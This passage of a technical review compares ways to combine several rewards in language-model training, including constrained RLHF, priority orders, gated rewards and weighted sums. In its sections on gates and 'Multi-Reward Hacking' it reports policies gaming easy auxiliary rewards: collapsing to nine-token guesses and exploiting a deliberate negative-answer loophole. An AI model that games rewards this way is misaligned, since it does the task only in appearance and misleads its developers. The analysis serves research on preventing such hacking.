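The limit applies to the average cost, which is weaker than the promise that safety comes first. Suppose $d$ is 0, 95 out of 100 responses each have a cost of −1, and the other five each have a cost of +10. The average is −0.45, so the policy passes with five very harmful responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF also offers no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to satisfy even the average constraint, and it supplies a guarantee that holds with high probability. Another successor, RAD, constrains the distribution of costs and not only the average, according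 to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026). This addresses the problem of the five harmful responses more directly.

*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025), or MOPO, extends the constrained approach to any number of objectives and uses preferences instead of reward scores. It measures each objective by the probability that a judge prefers the policy's response to that of a comparison policy. Each floor is therefore a probability, and a floor of 0.5 requires the policy to do at least as well as the comparison policy. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, describes the algorithm as iterative, with closed-form updates that work for models with billions of parameters. MOPO calls the objective it maximises "primary" and those with floors "secondary". A thresholded order would reverse these names, because the floors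 come first.

Safe RLHF and MOPO apply their limits to whole policies. Methods that instead apply an order to individual responses need a way to turn that order into numbers, because reinforcement learning requires numerical rewards and an order determines only which response is better, not by how much. Researchers have done this at several points in the training process.

### Ranking the signals when labelling

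*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Preference Design* (Bukharin, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents HERON, which uses an order of priority to label pairs of trajectories. For a language model, the trajectories are responses. A person ranks the available signals by importance, and a program compares the two trajectories on the most important one. If they differ by more than a margin $\delta_1$, the program labels the better one the winner. Otherwise, it moves on to the second signal, and so on. It discards pairs that are close on every signal. The labeled pairs train a reward model in the usual Bradley-Terry way, and ordinary reinforcement learning follows.

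The margins serve the purpose of a threshold by treating small differences as ties. Bukharin and colleagues set each margin to the standard deviation of its signal, and each level of the tree then decided a similar share of the comparisons in their traffic-light experiments. The labels depend only on relative sizes, so queue lengths and waiting times don't need a common scale. Doubling the size of a signal doubles its effective weight in a sum, but it doesn't change the tree's labels as long as the margin scales with it.

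However, comparisons with margins can be circular. Suppose both margins are 1, and three responses score (0, 4), (0.8, 2) and (1.6, 0), with the more important signal first. The first response beats the second, and the second beats the third, because each pair differs by only 0.8 on the important signal and the other signal decides. But the third beats the first, because they differ by 1.6 on the important signal. No reward model can reproduce all three labels, since it gives each response a single score. The trained reward is therefore a compromise and need not follow the order of priority everywhere.

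Bukharin and colleagues tested HERON on several problems. In traffic control, with six feedback signals, it beat weighted sums whose weights fell by a constant factor from one signal to the next. It even beat training directly on the formula used for evaluation. HERON took 25% longer to train on average, but an unrestricted search for good weights needed 5 to 15 times as many tuning runs. In programming, the signals were the share of tests passed, the type of error and similarity to an expert's program. HERON solved 1.72% of problems with one attempt and 10.19% with 50, compared with 1.71% and 9.81% for CodeRL, which used rewards set by hand.

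The language model test used Phi-2 and put correctness first, followed by helpfulness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Averaged over four automatic judges, HERON's responses beat those of the starting model 64.6% of the time. The rate was 57.1% for models trained on sums with decaying weights and 56.1% for sums with equal weights. But HERON used DPO, while both sums used REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm, so the gap may be due to the algorithm as much as the order.

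### Harmlessness first in preference pairs

Huang and colleagues build the order of priority into the pairs for preference training instead of using a reward model. In their method, Self-Priority Alignment (SPA), a model writes three or five responses to a prompt and scores each from 1 to 10 for harmlessness and for helpfulness. It then uses all of these to write an improved response. SPA keeps the prompt only if the improved response beats every earlier one on both scores, and it also drops prompts whose scores vary too much. In each remaining pair, SPA prefers the more harmless response and uses helpfulness only to break ties.

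After training on 300 prompts, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's harmlessness score rose from 9.62 to 9.90 and its helpfulness score from 5.23 to 7.14 on SafeRLHF, a set of safety-related prompts. GPT-4o did the scoring, and its judgments matched those of human judges in 76–94% of comparisons, depending on the model and dataset. On one unfamiliar test, the same trained model improved on both qualities. On another, WildGuard, its harmlessness rose from 8.22 to 9.29 but its helpfulness fell from 6.11 to 5.26, a trade-off that the order of priority allows.

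Huang and colleagues prove that, for bounded scores, a weighted sum $\lambda G_a + G_b$ ranks responses exactly as the strict order does if the weight $\lambda$ on the primary score $G_a$ is large enough. Their bound requires $\lambda$ to exceed twice the largest secondary score divided by the smallest gap between primary scores, which is 20 for whole-number scores from 1 to 10. But any weight above 9 is enough for those scores, because the secondary scores can differ by at most 9.

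One of the paper's baselines labels pairs by a weighted sum that counts harmlessness nine times as much as helpfulness. It differs from the strict order only when one response is a single point more harmless and the other is the full nine points more helpful, which it scores as a tie. The baseline therefore tests almost the same order of priority, with the same loss function. It matched SPA's harmlessness score of 9.90 but scored only 6.17 for helpfulness. The order of priority can hardly explain that difference. The improved responses and the filtering, which the baseline's description does not include, are more likely causes.

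Two details of SPA limit the effect of its strict order. First, an improved response that passes the filter beats all the others on both scores, so those pairs would be labeled the same way under any positive weights. The order matters only for pairs of ordinary samples whose two scores conflict, which are the pairs it was designed for. Second, the loss plays down these pairs, because it weights each pair by the difference between the responses' total scores, raised to a power. If the winner is two points more harmless and two points less helpful, the totals are equal and the pair has no weight.

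### Rewards that fall at the threshold

An early priority rule in a large public model is the one in Meta's Llama 2 (2023), which had separate reward models for safety and helpfulness. Training used the safety score if the prompt was likely to invite unsafe answers or if the response's safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise it used the helpfulness score:

$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} r_{\text{safety}}(x,y) & \text{if the prompt is sensitive or } r_{\text{safety}}(x,y) < 0.15 \\ r_{\text{helpful}}(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

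The two scores are never added together, so helpfulness cannot compensate for a safety score below the threshold. But the reward can fall as a response becomes safer. On an ordinary prompt, a response with 0.14 for safety receives 0.14, while one with 0.90 for safety and 0.10 for helpfulness receives 0.10, so the less safe response ranks higher. The damage is limited because a response below the safety threshold can never receive more than 0.15.

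A newer rule lacks even that protection. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to write research proposals. Another model judges each proposal against nine yes-or-no checks. Five are primary: grounding in earlier work, feasibility, a clear problem, treatment of risks and a sound method. The other four, on layout, writing, innovation and length, are secondary. Writing $p$ and $s$ for the numbers of primary and secondary checks that a proposal passes, the published reward is

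$$R = \begin{cases} p & \text{if } p \ge 4 \\ p + s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The paper calls this reward lexicographic. It argues that the reward should concentrate on the primary checks once a proposal passes nearly all of them, and that before then the full sum should give the policy more to learn from. Together, these two choices reverse the order of priority, although the reason for each sounds sensible. The table compares the published reward with a gate, which adds the secondary checks only when $p \ge 4$, and with a sum that counts each primary check five times.

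| Primary checks passed | Secondary checks passed | Published reward | Gate | $5p + s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 14 |
| 3 | 4 | **7** | 3 | 19 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 24 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | **9** | **29** |

A proposal that passes three of the five primary checks and all the secondary ones earns 7, the highest possible reward. A perfect proposal earns 5, less than one that fails three primary checks. Revising the top-scoring proposal so that it passes a fourth primary check lowers the reward by 3 points.

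To prevent this, the lowest reward above a threshold must be at least as high as the highest reward below it. ALaRM meets this condition by keeping its aspect rewards positive, and so does the instruction-following reward in Nemotron-Cascade. The gate in the table also meets it, but above the threshold, secondary checks can still outweigh the fifth primary check. The last column gives a strict order, because one primary check is worth more than all four secondary checks together.

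Judging by the published scores, EvoIdeator's policy spent much of its time on the lower branch. After training, its first drafts passed an average of 1.5 primary checks and its revised proposals 3.2. If the checks were independent, about a third of the revised proposals and almost none of the first drafts would have reached the threshold. Most of the training reward would then have been a plain sum of all nine checks. That may be why the policy still improved, from 2.7 primary checks per revised proposal to 3.2. (A different model judged the proposals during training, so the proportions then may have differed.)

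The revised proposals outscored those of Gemini 3 Flash, a much larger model, on four of the five primary checks but did worse on innovation and length. The paper attributes this pattern to its priority rule. But it does not compare the rule with a plain sum, and the formula would not produce such a priority. A policy that got better at the primary checks would also have reached the drop at $p = 4$ more often.

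### Protecting the order in the update

Even with a well-built reward, training must still convert scores into advantages. In *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026) enforce the order of priority at this step. They describe *advantage priority inversion*, in which a response does worse than average on the primary objective but so well on the auxiliary one that training reinforces it. Lowering the auxiliary weight makes this rarer but doesn't rule it out, because the sizes of the advantages vary from group to group.

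Their method, PAPO, computes a primary advantage $A_p$ and an auxiliary advantage $A_a$ separately. If the two have the same sign, it adds them, with a weight $\alpha$ on the auxiliary one. If they conflict, it uses

$$A = A_p\left[1 - \tanh\!\left(\frac{\alpha |A_a|}{|A_p|}\right)\right]$$

The bracketed term always lies between 0 and 1, so a conflicting auxiliary signal can shrink the primary advantage almost to zero but cannot change its sign. In PPO, Yuan and colleagues apply the rule to each token and train a separate value estimate for each of the two objectives.

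As a final step, GRPO centres and rescales the results within each group. The figures below show the effect for an invented group of four responses with $\alpha = 1$.

| Response | Correct | Within length limit | Plain sum, final advantage | PAPO before centring | PAPO, final advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | +1.00 | +1.18 | +1.51 |
| 2 | No | Yes | +1.00 | −0.003 | +0.29 |
| 3 and 4 | No | No | −1.00 | −1.15 | −0.90 |

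The plain sum reinforces the short wrong answer as strongly as the long correct one. PAPO separates them clearly, but the final step subtracts the group's average, which is negative here, so the wrong answer still gets a positive advantage and becomes more likely. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this centring can change an advantage's sign. They prove that a response with a positive primary advantage always ranks above one with a negative primary advantage.

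That is less than a full lexicographic order if the primary score has more than two levels. For example, suppose two responses are both better than average on the primary objective, one with a primary advantage of 1.0 and a secondary advantage of −1.0, and the other with 0.2 and 1.0. PAPO gives them 0.24 and 1.2, so the response that is worse on the primary objective scores higher. This doesn't happen when answers are either right or wrong, because all the correct answers in a group have the same primary advantage.

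Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics, with correctness as the primary reward and a limit of 8,000 tokens as the auxiliary one. They tested it with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, and with sampling. The figures are averages over six benchmarks, in per cent.

| Training | Accuracy, greedy | Within limit, greedy | Accuracy, sampled | Within limit, sampled |
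|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4 | 56.7 | 53.9 | 56.6 |
| GRPO on the sum | 51.0 | 81.2 | 52.5 | 96.9 |
| GDPO | 50.9 | 77.6 | 52.3 | 97.7 |
| PAPO | 59.9 | 87.6 | 60.0 | 89.9 |

Both kinds of sum made the model less accurate than before training, while PAPO made it more accurate. With greedy decoding, PAPO also kept more answers within the limit than the sums did, but with sampling it kept fewer. The sampled results look more like what a priority rule should produce, which is higher accuracy with somewhat less control over length. In a test of tool use, PAPO raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.9% with the same number of tool calls as the plain sum.

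The main comparison gives the plain sum equal weights, so staying within the limit counts as much as being right. Yuan and colleagues also varied $\alpha$ and report that PAPO remained more accurate across the values they tried. The table does not include a gate on correctness, although they criticise gates for discarding information about wrong answers.

### Choosing a teacher by the first unmet objective

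Jang and colleagues combine an order of priority with on-policy distillation, in which a student learns from a teacher's token probabilities, as in Nemotron-Cascade 2. They first train a specialist for each objective or group of related objectives. The student then writes several responses to each prompt, and a program checks each response against the objectives in order. The specialist for the first objective a response fails teaches the student on that response. A response fails a right-or-wrong objective if it gets less than full marks, and a continuously scored objective if it scores below the average for that prompt's responses. If a response passes every check, the student acts as its own teacher, which leaves the response almost unchanged.

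This rule sends every wrong answer to the correctness specialist, however concise it is. The conciseness specialist teaches only responses that are correct and soundly reasoned, but its advice on those could still push the student towards less accurate reasoning. A second step guards against this. For each token, the program writes the change in log-probabilities that each teacher would make as a vector. Let $d$ be the chosen teacher's vector and $v$ that of a teacher with higher priority. If they point in partly opposite directions, so that $\langle d, v\rangle < 0$, the program removes the opposing part:

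$$d \;\leftarrow\; d - \frac{\langle d, v\rangle}{\|v\|^2}\, v$$

For example, if $v = (1, 0)$ and $d = (-2, 3)$, then $d$ becomes $(0, 3)$. If the vectors agree or are at right angles, $d$ doesn't change. Jang and colleagues call the method a local heuristic, because one pass through the higher-priority teachers can leave some conflicts unresolved and the calculation only approximates the effect on the model's parameters.

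They tested it on competition mathematics with a model of about 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token. The main measure is *retained gain*, the share of a specialist's improvement over the starting model that the combined model keeps. In the larger experiment, four specialists covered five objectives, which the table lists in order of priority. All figures are percentages.

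| Method | Correct answer | Correct reasoning | Verification | Efficiency | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO, weights 25:1:1 | −26 | 6 | −36 | 36 | 46 |
| Averaged parameters, correctness emphasised | 31 | 64 | 4 | 19 | 29 |
| Reward with a gate on correctness | 57 | 56 | 3 | 31 | 25 |
| Choice of teacher only | 54 | 70 | −18 | 4 | 40 |
| Choice of teacher and removal of conflicts | **91** | **89** | −7 | −2 | 28 |
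| Reasoning-correctness specialist alone | 100 | 100 | 8 | −9 | 13 |

The full method preserves the two top objectives far better than the other ways of combining objectives. Choosing teachers at random gave −54% for correct answers, so matching the teacher to the fault matters. With weighted sums, a safe weight can be hard to find. With equal weights, GDPO cut the average response from 16,300 tokens to 6,200, and accuracy fell from 71.1% to 55.9%. Even with a weight of 25 on correctness, accuracy was 70.0%, still below the starting point.

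The percentages make small differences look large. The best specialist improved accuracy by only about four points, so the gap between retaining 91% and 57% of that gain is about 1.4 percentage points of accuracy. The standard errors on those two percentages are 15 and 9.5 points. Jang and colleagues repeated only their two-specialist experiment with different random seeds. The method also requires training every specialist first, and each takes a 300-step run, the same length as the run for each rival reward.

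The last row of the table is a harder case for a strict order. The reasoning-correctness specialist scores higher than the combined model on both top objectives, so a strict order would choose the specialist without considering conciseness, on which the combined model retains 28% and the specialist 13%. The difference on the first objective is well within the margin of error. A developer who wants the combined model has to treat small differences as ties, as HERON does, and so has to decide how much accuracy to give up.

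A long list of priorities also causes what Jang and colleagues call starvation. A specialist low on the list affects training only through responses that pass every earlier check, and on hard problems few do. Verification and efficiency, third and fourth on the list, both ended slightly below where they started.

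## Does a gate beat a weighted sum?

In published comparisons, a gate usually beats a weighted sum, and the margin is widest when the auxiliary reward is much easier to earn than the primary one. ALaRM's experiments are the weakest part of this evidence.

### ALaRM's results

Lai and colleagues trained the same starting policy in four ways: on the holistic reward alone, on the aspect reward alone, on their sum, and with the gate. The question-answering task had 3,853 training questions and 948 test questions. They ran each method with three random seeds and averaged the results.

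| Training | Holistic score, questions | Factuality rate | Answer length, tokens | Holistic score, translation | Grammar error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic reward alone | 0.608 | 73.6% | 87.8 | 0.919 | 1.203% |
| Aspect reward alone | 0.538 | **75.2%** | 116.8 | 0.908 | **1.190%** |
| Weighted sum | 0.598 | 73.8% | 98.5 | 0.918 | 1.197% |
| ALaRM | **0.617** | **75.2%** | 97.6 | **0.928** | 1.203% |

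In question answering, ALaRM came first on the holistic score and tied for first on factuality, while the weighted sum fell between the two single rewards on both measures. The gaps were small. For example, ALaRM's answers contained roughly one more correct sentence in every 70 than the weighted sum's. In translation, only the holistic score improved.

The same reward models and grammar checker supplied both the training rewards and these scores. As a separate check, Lai and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to choose between pairs of outputs. They ran each comparison twice, swapping the order the second time, and kept a verdict only if both runs agreed. The table gives the percentage of decided comparisons that ALaRM won.

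| ALaRM against | Question answering | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic reward alone | 59.06 ± 1.87 | 51.03 ± 1.70 |
| Aspect reward alone | 49.23 ± 4.01 | 52.15 ± 2.09 |
| Weighted sum | 53.96 ± 5.94 | 52.02 ± 3.05 |

If the ± figures are standard deviations over the three runs, the 95% interval for ALaRM's win rate against the weighted sum is about 39% to 69% in question answering and 44% to 60% in translation. Of the six comparisons, only the one against the holistic reward alone in question answering clearly differs from 50%. ALaRM's win rate against the factuality reward alone was roughly 50%, so this judge's verdicts are no evidence that the gate added anything to that reward.

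The choice of second reward seems to have mattered more than the rule for combining it with the first. Lai and colleagues tried each candidate aspect in turn as the gated reward, and GPT-3.5 compared the resulting policies. Those trained with factuality or relevance won about 55% of their comparisons with the other variants, while those trained with completeness or length won about 45%.

In pairwise comparisons, ALaRM's translations had a lower grammar error rate than the weighted sum's 59.4% of the time, but their average error rate was slightly higher. The pairwise result is probably less favorable to ALaRM than it looks, and length may explain the mismatch. When two translations contain the same number of errors, the longer one has fewer errors per token and wins, and ALaRM's translations were half a token longer on average.

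### More than one difference

The comparison between ALaRM and the weighted sum does not isolate the gate's effect, because only ALaRM passes its aspect scores through a sigmoid, which makes them all positive. A three-sentence answer that passes the threshold therefore gains at least 1.13 even if every sentence is false, and 1.87 if every sentence is true. Most of this gain is a bonus for a high holistic score, and the weighted sum has no such bonus.

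Such a bonus could explain the odd result in the first table, where ALaRM has a higher holistic score than a policy trained only on the holistic reward. Both runs were short, and PPO's KL penalty limits how far a policy moves from its starting model, so the holistic-only policy may not have reached the best possible score. A bonus at the threshold makes the reward larger relative to that penalty. A developer might get the same effect by giving the holistic reward a higher weight, with no gate and no second reward.

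The weights in the sum also look poorly chosen. Adding the factuality reward raised the factuality rate by only 0.2 points over holistic training, whereas training on factuality alone raised it by 1.6 points. Giving factuality more weight was the obvious next step, but Lai and colleagues report no search over the sum's weights like the trials they used to adjust ALaRM's holistic weight.

The weighted sum also rewards padding. About three quarters of sentences are correct, so an average sentence adds 0.25 to the reward under the sum, compared with about 0.56 under ALaRM's sigmoid. Despite this stronger incentive, ALaRM did not produce longer answers than the sum.

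Finally, T5-large is a 2019 model with fewer than a billion parameters, and GPT-3.5 is a weak judge by current standards.

### Correct answers within a length limit

Liu and colleagues ran a better-controlled test in their work on GDPO, which normalises each reward separately. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on 40,000 competition mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct final answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens, each 0 or 1. In the gated version, the policy earned the length reward only if the answer was also correct. Nothing else changed, so reshaping could not confound the comparison. They also tried four weights on the length reward.

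The table shows results on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. Each cell gives accuracy, then the share of answers over the limit. Before this training, the model scored 55.4% and exceeded the limit in 85.6% of its answers.

| Length weight | Sum, GRPO | Gate, GRPO | Sum, GDPO | Gate, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.3% / 29.2% | 53.1% / 0.2% | 57.7% / 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% / 2.5% | 55.5% / 38.3% | 54.4% / 1.5% | 56.0% / 31.9% |
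| 0.5 | 52.1% / 2.3% | 56.5% / 43.8% | 53.8% / 0.8% | 57.7% / 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% / 4.9% | 56.8% / 51.2% | 54.7% / 3.9% | 57.7% / 32.8% |

Lowering the weight in the sum to 0.75 or 0.5 changed little. At 0.25, the length limit loosened slightly. All eight weighted-sum runs left the model less accurate than at the start, while seven of the eight gated runs made it more accurate.

The training curves fit this pattern. When Liu and colleagues trained a smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter model on the sum, nearly all its responses met the limit within the first 100 steps, but its correctness fell over the same period. With the gate, the 7-billion-parameter model's correctness dipped only slightly before recovering.

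With equal weights under GDPO, the gate raised AIME accuracy by 4.6 points, but it also raised the share of over-length answers by about 12 points. Under GRPO, the increases were 3.1 and about 27 points. Averaged over all five benchmarks, the gate and the weighted sum both reached 68.3% accuracy under GRPO with equal weights. In the other seven pairs of runs, the gate was ahead by about two points.

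A developer who cares mainly about accuracy would choose the gate on these numbers, but they do not establish that it offers a better trade-off. That would require comparing a gate and a sum that produce equally many long answers, and the two sets of runs hardly overlap on that measure. The exception is one benchmark, Minerva, where under GDPO the sum with a weight of 0.25 scored 54.1% with 1.1% of answers over the limit, and the gate with a weight of 1 scored 53.4% with 1.0% over. The sweep goes no lower than 0.25, just where reducing the weight starts to have an effect, and a weight of 0.05 might have given results like the gate's.

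The AIME differences are also noisy. The 2024 competition has only 30 problems, so 4.6 points is about 1.4 problems. Liu and colleagues averaged five runs per method in their tool-calling experiment but report no repeated runs for this one.

### Why a small weight does not restrain an easy reward

Suppose the policy writes 16 responses to a hard problem. All are wrong, and four are within the length limit. With a length weight of $w$, those four receive a reward of $w$ and the rest receive 0. Because GRPO ignores the overall scale of the rewards, the short wrong answers get an advantage of +1.73 and the long ones get −0.58, whether $w$ is 1 or 0.001.

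Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) identify this in *Multi-Reward Hacking* as the reason no fixed weight is safe under GRPO. The weight affects the update only when the group contains at least three different reward totals. The policy therefore gets a full-strength update toward brevity on the hardest problems, which most need long reasoning. With a gate, all 16 responses receive 0 and the group does not affect the update. This probably explains both the higher accuracy and the extra length in Liu and colleagues' results.

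GDPO applies the weight $w$ after normalising, so the weight keeps its effect. But dividing each reward by its own standard deviation magnifies rare failures. Suppose half of the 16 responses are correct, and only one response, which is correct, is too long. Its correctness contributes +1 to its advantage, while its length contributes $-3.87w$. Training therefore discourages this correct answer unless $w$ is below about 0.26. That may be why Liu and colleagues saw a clear change only at 0.25.

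A weighted sum can also fail without normalisation. Li and colleagues analyse a simplified choice between two behaviours. A quick guess always earns the auxiliary reward, worth $w$, while a serious attempt earns the primary reward, worth 1, with probability $\rho$. If no response can earn both, the guess earns more on average whenever $w > \rho$. With equal weights ($w = 1$), this holds unless the attempt always succeeds. Guessing is then the best policy for the reward as written, so the developer has chosen the wrong weight.

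Without the division by the standard deviation, any weight below $\rho$ would fix this. Li and colleagues computed how far GRPO's division changes the limit, for groups of eight responses:

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Largest safe weight without the division | With the division, if the policy mostly makes attempts at first | With the division, if it mostly guesses at first |
|---|---|---|---|
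| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | none |

The division makes the sum safer for easy problems but removes the safe range of weights for hard ones. At a success rate of 0.2 or lower, training led to guessing from both starting points at every weight tested, down to a thousandth of the primary reward. A real training set mixes easy and hard problems, and the sum applies the same weight to all of them. Li and colleagues prove that with a gate, the serious attempt wins in this model for any success rate above zero.

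### When the sum collapses

Li and colleagues then tested the prediction by training two Qwen3 language models on hard mathematics problems, with correctness as the primary reward. One experiment added an auxiliary reward for answers shorter than 200 tokens. The other added one for negative final answers, a deliberate loophole, since only about 5% of the problems have a negative solution.

Their gated reward is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.5 for a correct one and 1 for a correct one that also earns the auxiliary reward. Under GRPO this is the same as Liu and colleagues' gate with a weight of 1. The table shows the percentage of test problems with at least one correct answer out of four.

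| Training reward | 4B, brevity | Average length, tokens | 4B, negative answers | 1.7B, brevity | 1.7B, negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 63.4 | 310 | 63.4 | 48.1 | 48.1 |
| Equal sum | 22.0 | 9 | 4.1 | 13.8 | 2.6 |
| Sum weighted 0.9 to 0.1 | 21.3 | 9 | 61.6 | 20.2 | 4.0 |
| Reward only if both succeed | 21.9 | 9 | 5.1 | 14.2 | 38.7 |
| Gate | 58.1 | 175 | 63.2 | 45.3 | 49.4 |

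When the correctness and brevity rewards were added with equal weight, both models stopped reasoning and wrote a nine-token guess. Weighting correctness nine times as heavily as the auxiliary reward prevented a collapse in only one of the four cases. Li and colleagues also tried several auxiliary weights between 0.1 and 0.5 on the smaller model with the negative-answer reward. Smaller weights delayed the collapse, but by the end of every run the model gave almost only negative answers.

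The fourth row is equivalent to multiplying the two scores, the alternative from the ALaRM discussion. It also led to nine-token guesses with the brevity reward, because a guess is sometimes right and a long correct solution gets no reward. The gate's intermediate reward for a correct but long answer evidently matters. The logarithmic transformation of Wang, Nagpal and colleagues did no better than a plain sum here. Each 0-or-1 score still has only two possible values after the transformation, so GRPO's normalisation turns their sum back into the plain sum.

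Li and colleagues tested a constraint that required at least half of the responses to earn the auxiliary reward, and they adjusted the reward's weight to meet that target. Once the policy exceeded the target, the weight fell to zero within about 20 steps, and training continued on correctness alone. With the brevity reward, the 4-billion-parameter model still ended with nine-token guesses and solved 22.2% of the problems. Rewarding brevity for a short period at the start was enough to prevent the model from recovering, presumably because it no longer produced any reasoning for the correctness reward to reinforce.

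The gate with the brevity reward also lowered accuracy compared with correctness alone, by 5.3 percentage points on the larger model and 2.8 on the smaller one, but it made answers 44% and 33% shorter. In a programming experiment with a reward for fast programs, the gate did not lower accuracy. The 4-billion-parameter model solved 59.5% of problems with the gate, 59.3% with correctness alone and 35.0% with the equal sum. With the gate, its programs ran about 11% faster than with correctness alone.

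These conditions were close to the worst case for a sum. Responses were limited to 512 tokens, and the larger model's averaged 497 before training. Most were presumably cut off before reaching an answer, and the model solved only 7.6% of the problems. It therefore rarely earned the correctness reward at first, while brevity was easy to learn. Liu and colleagues' model could already solve more than half of the AIME problems, and training it with GRPO on the equal sum lowered its accuracy by five points rather than removing most of its ability. How much a gate helps depends largely on how hard the primary reward is to earn at the start.

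A gate also requires the developer to decide which reward is primary. Li and colleagues automated this choice by training briefly on each reward alone and picking the one that moved the policy least from its starting point. They reasoned that shortcuts tend to produce text the original model would rarely write. The procedure selected correctness every time, as a person would have.

### Other tests of the gate

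*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent for which a plain sum had failed. The repair made the auxiliary rewards depend on $F_1$, a measure of answer accuracy between 0 and 1:

$$R = F_1 + F_1 \cdot \sigma(F_1) \cdot (\text{grounding} + \text{cost} + \text{redundancy} + \text{action penalty})$$

A wrong answer gets no auxiliary reward. The gate opens gradually, so an answer with $F_1 = 0.5$ gets 43% of the auxiliary reward that a fully correct one would. Most of the gating comes from multiplying by $F_1$, since the sigmoid only rises from 0.5 to 0.73 as $F_1$ goes from 0 to 1.

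*Beyond Inference-Time Search* (2026) made a similar comparison while training a model to write reusable solvers. The main method rewarded a solution's quality only if the solution broke none of the problem's constraints. The alternative used a graded penalty, so a good solution with a small violation still earned partial credit. This resembles a sum, because enough quality can offset a violation. The strict rule gave better results on one task, and the paper describes it as a useful "feasibility-first" signal.

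### Where a gate is not enough

A gate only limits the reward for a failing response. Among responses that pass, the auxiliary reward still counts in full, and Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) found in *CONCUR* that this can do serious damage. They trained three models on a mixture of mathematics, programming, instruction following and writing. Every task had a gated length reward, and writing also had a gated score from a general reward model.

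On every model, removing all of these auxiliary rewards from GDPO raised mathematics scores by more than seven points and lowered writing scores by more than four. For mathematics, a gated length reward was therefore much worse than none.

The cause is again normalisation. Suppose that all eight responses to a problem are correct and that one scores 0.01 lower than the others because it is slightly too long. The responses differ only in their length scores, and GDPO scales the 0.01 difference up to an advantage of −2.47. In a group where four responses are correct with full marks for length and four are wrong, each wrong response gets −1.87. The slightly long correct response is therefore penalised more than a wrong one. Towards the end of training, all the responses were correct in 16% of the mathematics groups.

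Halving the auxiliary weights improved mathematics scores far less than removing the auxiliary rewards did. Leng and colleagues instead adjust the auxiliary scores within each group, by as little as possible, so that their order never conflicts with the primary reward's. They also give equal auxiliary scores to all responses with full marks on the primary reward. For Qwen3-4B, this method raised the average over 15 benchmarks from 54.3 to 58.7, and mathematics from 41.3 to 48.8. However, it also means that the length reward no longer favours the shorter of two correct mathematics answers to the same problem, and scores for length on correct mathematics answers fell during training.

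Leng and colleagues did not train on an ungated sum, so their experiment can't show which method is better. They did include a baseline trained on the primary reward alone. Liu and colleagues' experiment lacks that baseline, so its results can't show how much accuracy on AIME was lost by using the gate to shorten answers.

### A test that would isolate the gate

A fair comparison would give the gate and the weighted sum the same auxiliary scores, reshaped in the same way. For ALaRM, it would also need a third run that adds a fixed bonus above the threshold, regardless of factuality. If that run matched ALaRM's holistic score, the bonus would explain the improvement in that score.

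A developer would need to search equally hard for good weights for both methods, trying values well below 0.25 for easy rewards. They could then compare the methods' accuracy at equal length, or their factuality at equal general quality. They should also run the sum without GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Li and colleagues tested that version only with equal weights, for which their analysis predicts a collapse. The most promising untested alternative to the gate is a sum with a small weight and no division.

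More runs are also needed. If results vary between seeds as much as ALaRM's did against the weighted sum, it would take about 12 runs per method to distinguish a 54% win rate from 50%.

The larger gap in the evidence concerns the type of primary reward. Liu and colleagues and Li and colleagues used current methods on newer models, but their primary reward was for correct answers, which a program can check, whereas ALaRM used a learned score for general quality. Nobody has repeated ALaRM's comparison on a current model with a properly tuned weighted sum, so the strong results for gates based on correctness may not carry over to gates based on a learned score.

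## What a threshold does to the training signal

An answer to a mathematics problem is either right or wrong, but a learned score for general quality is continuous, so a developer who gates on it has to choose a cut-off. Two responses of almost equal quality can then earn very different rewards because they fall on opposite sides. The gate also does nothing to protect the primary reward once a response has passed. Researchers have proposed fixes for both problems.

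### Which way the reward jumps

PPO and GRPO can train on a reward that jumps at a threshold because they use only the reward of each sampled response, not the reward function's slope. The policy's average reward still changes smoothly as its probabilities change. Any harm comes from how the reward ranks responses near the threshold, which depends on the direction of the jump.

In this invented example, all responses have the same length and the threshold is 0.6. One rule subtracts a length penalty of 0.25 from scores above the threshold, another adds a bonus of 0.25 to those scores, and a third uses no threshold and multiplies every score by 0.75.

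| Quality | Penalty above 0.6 | Bonus above 0.6 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | **0.59** | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| 0.80 | 0.55 | 1.05 | 0.60 |

Under the penalty, the response just below the threshold earns more reward than every response with a quality between 0.6 and 0.84, so training can keep the policy's responses mediocre. The bonus ranks the responses correctly but turns a quality gap of 0.02 into a reward gap of 0.27, while the product ranks them correctly without such a jump.

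### Multiplying by a length factor

Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, use such a product to stop responses from growing longer during training. Their method, *group relative reward rescaling* (GR³), multiplies the task reward $R$ by a length factor $S$:

$$\hat R = R \cdot S, \qquad S = \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}$$

Here $\ell$ is the response's length, $\bar\ell$ is the average length in its group, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\alpha = 0.33$, the value used for mathematics, a response of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60%.

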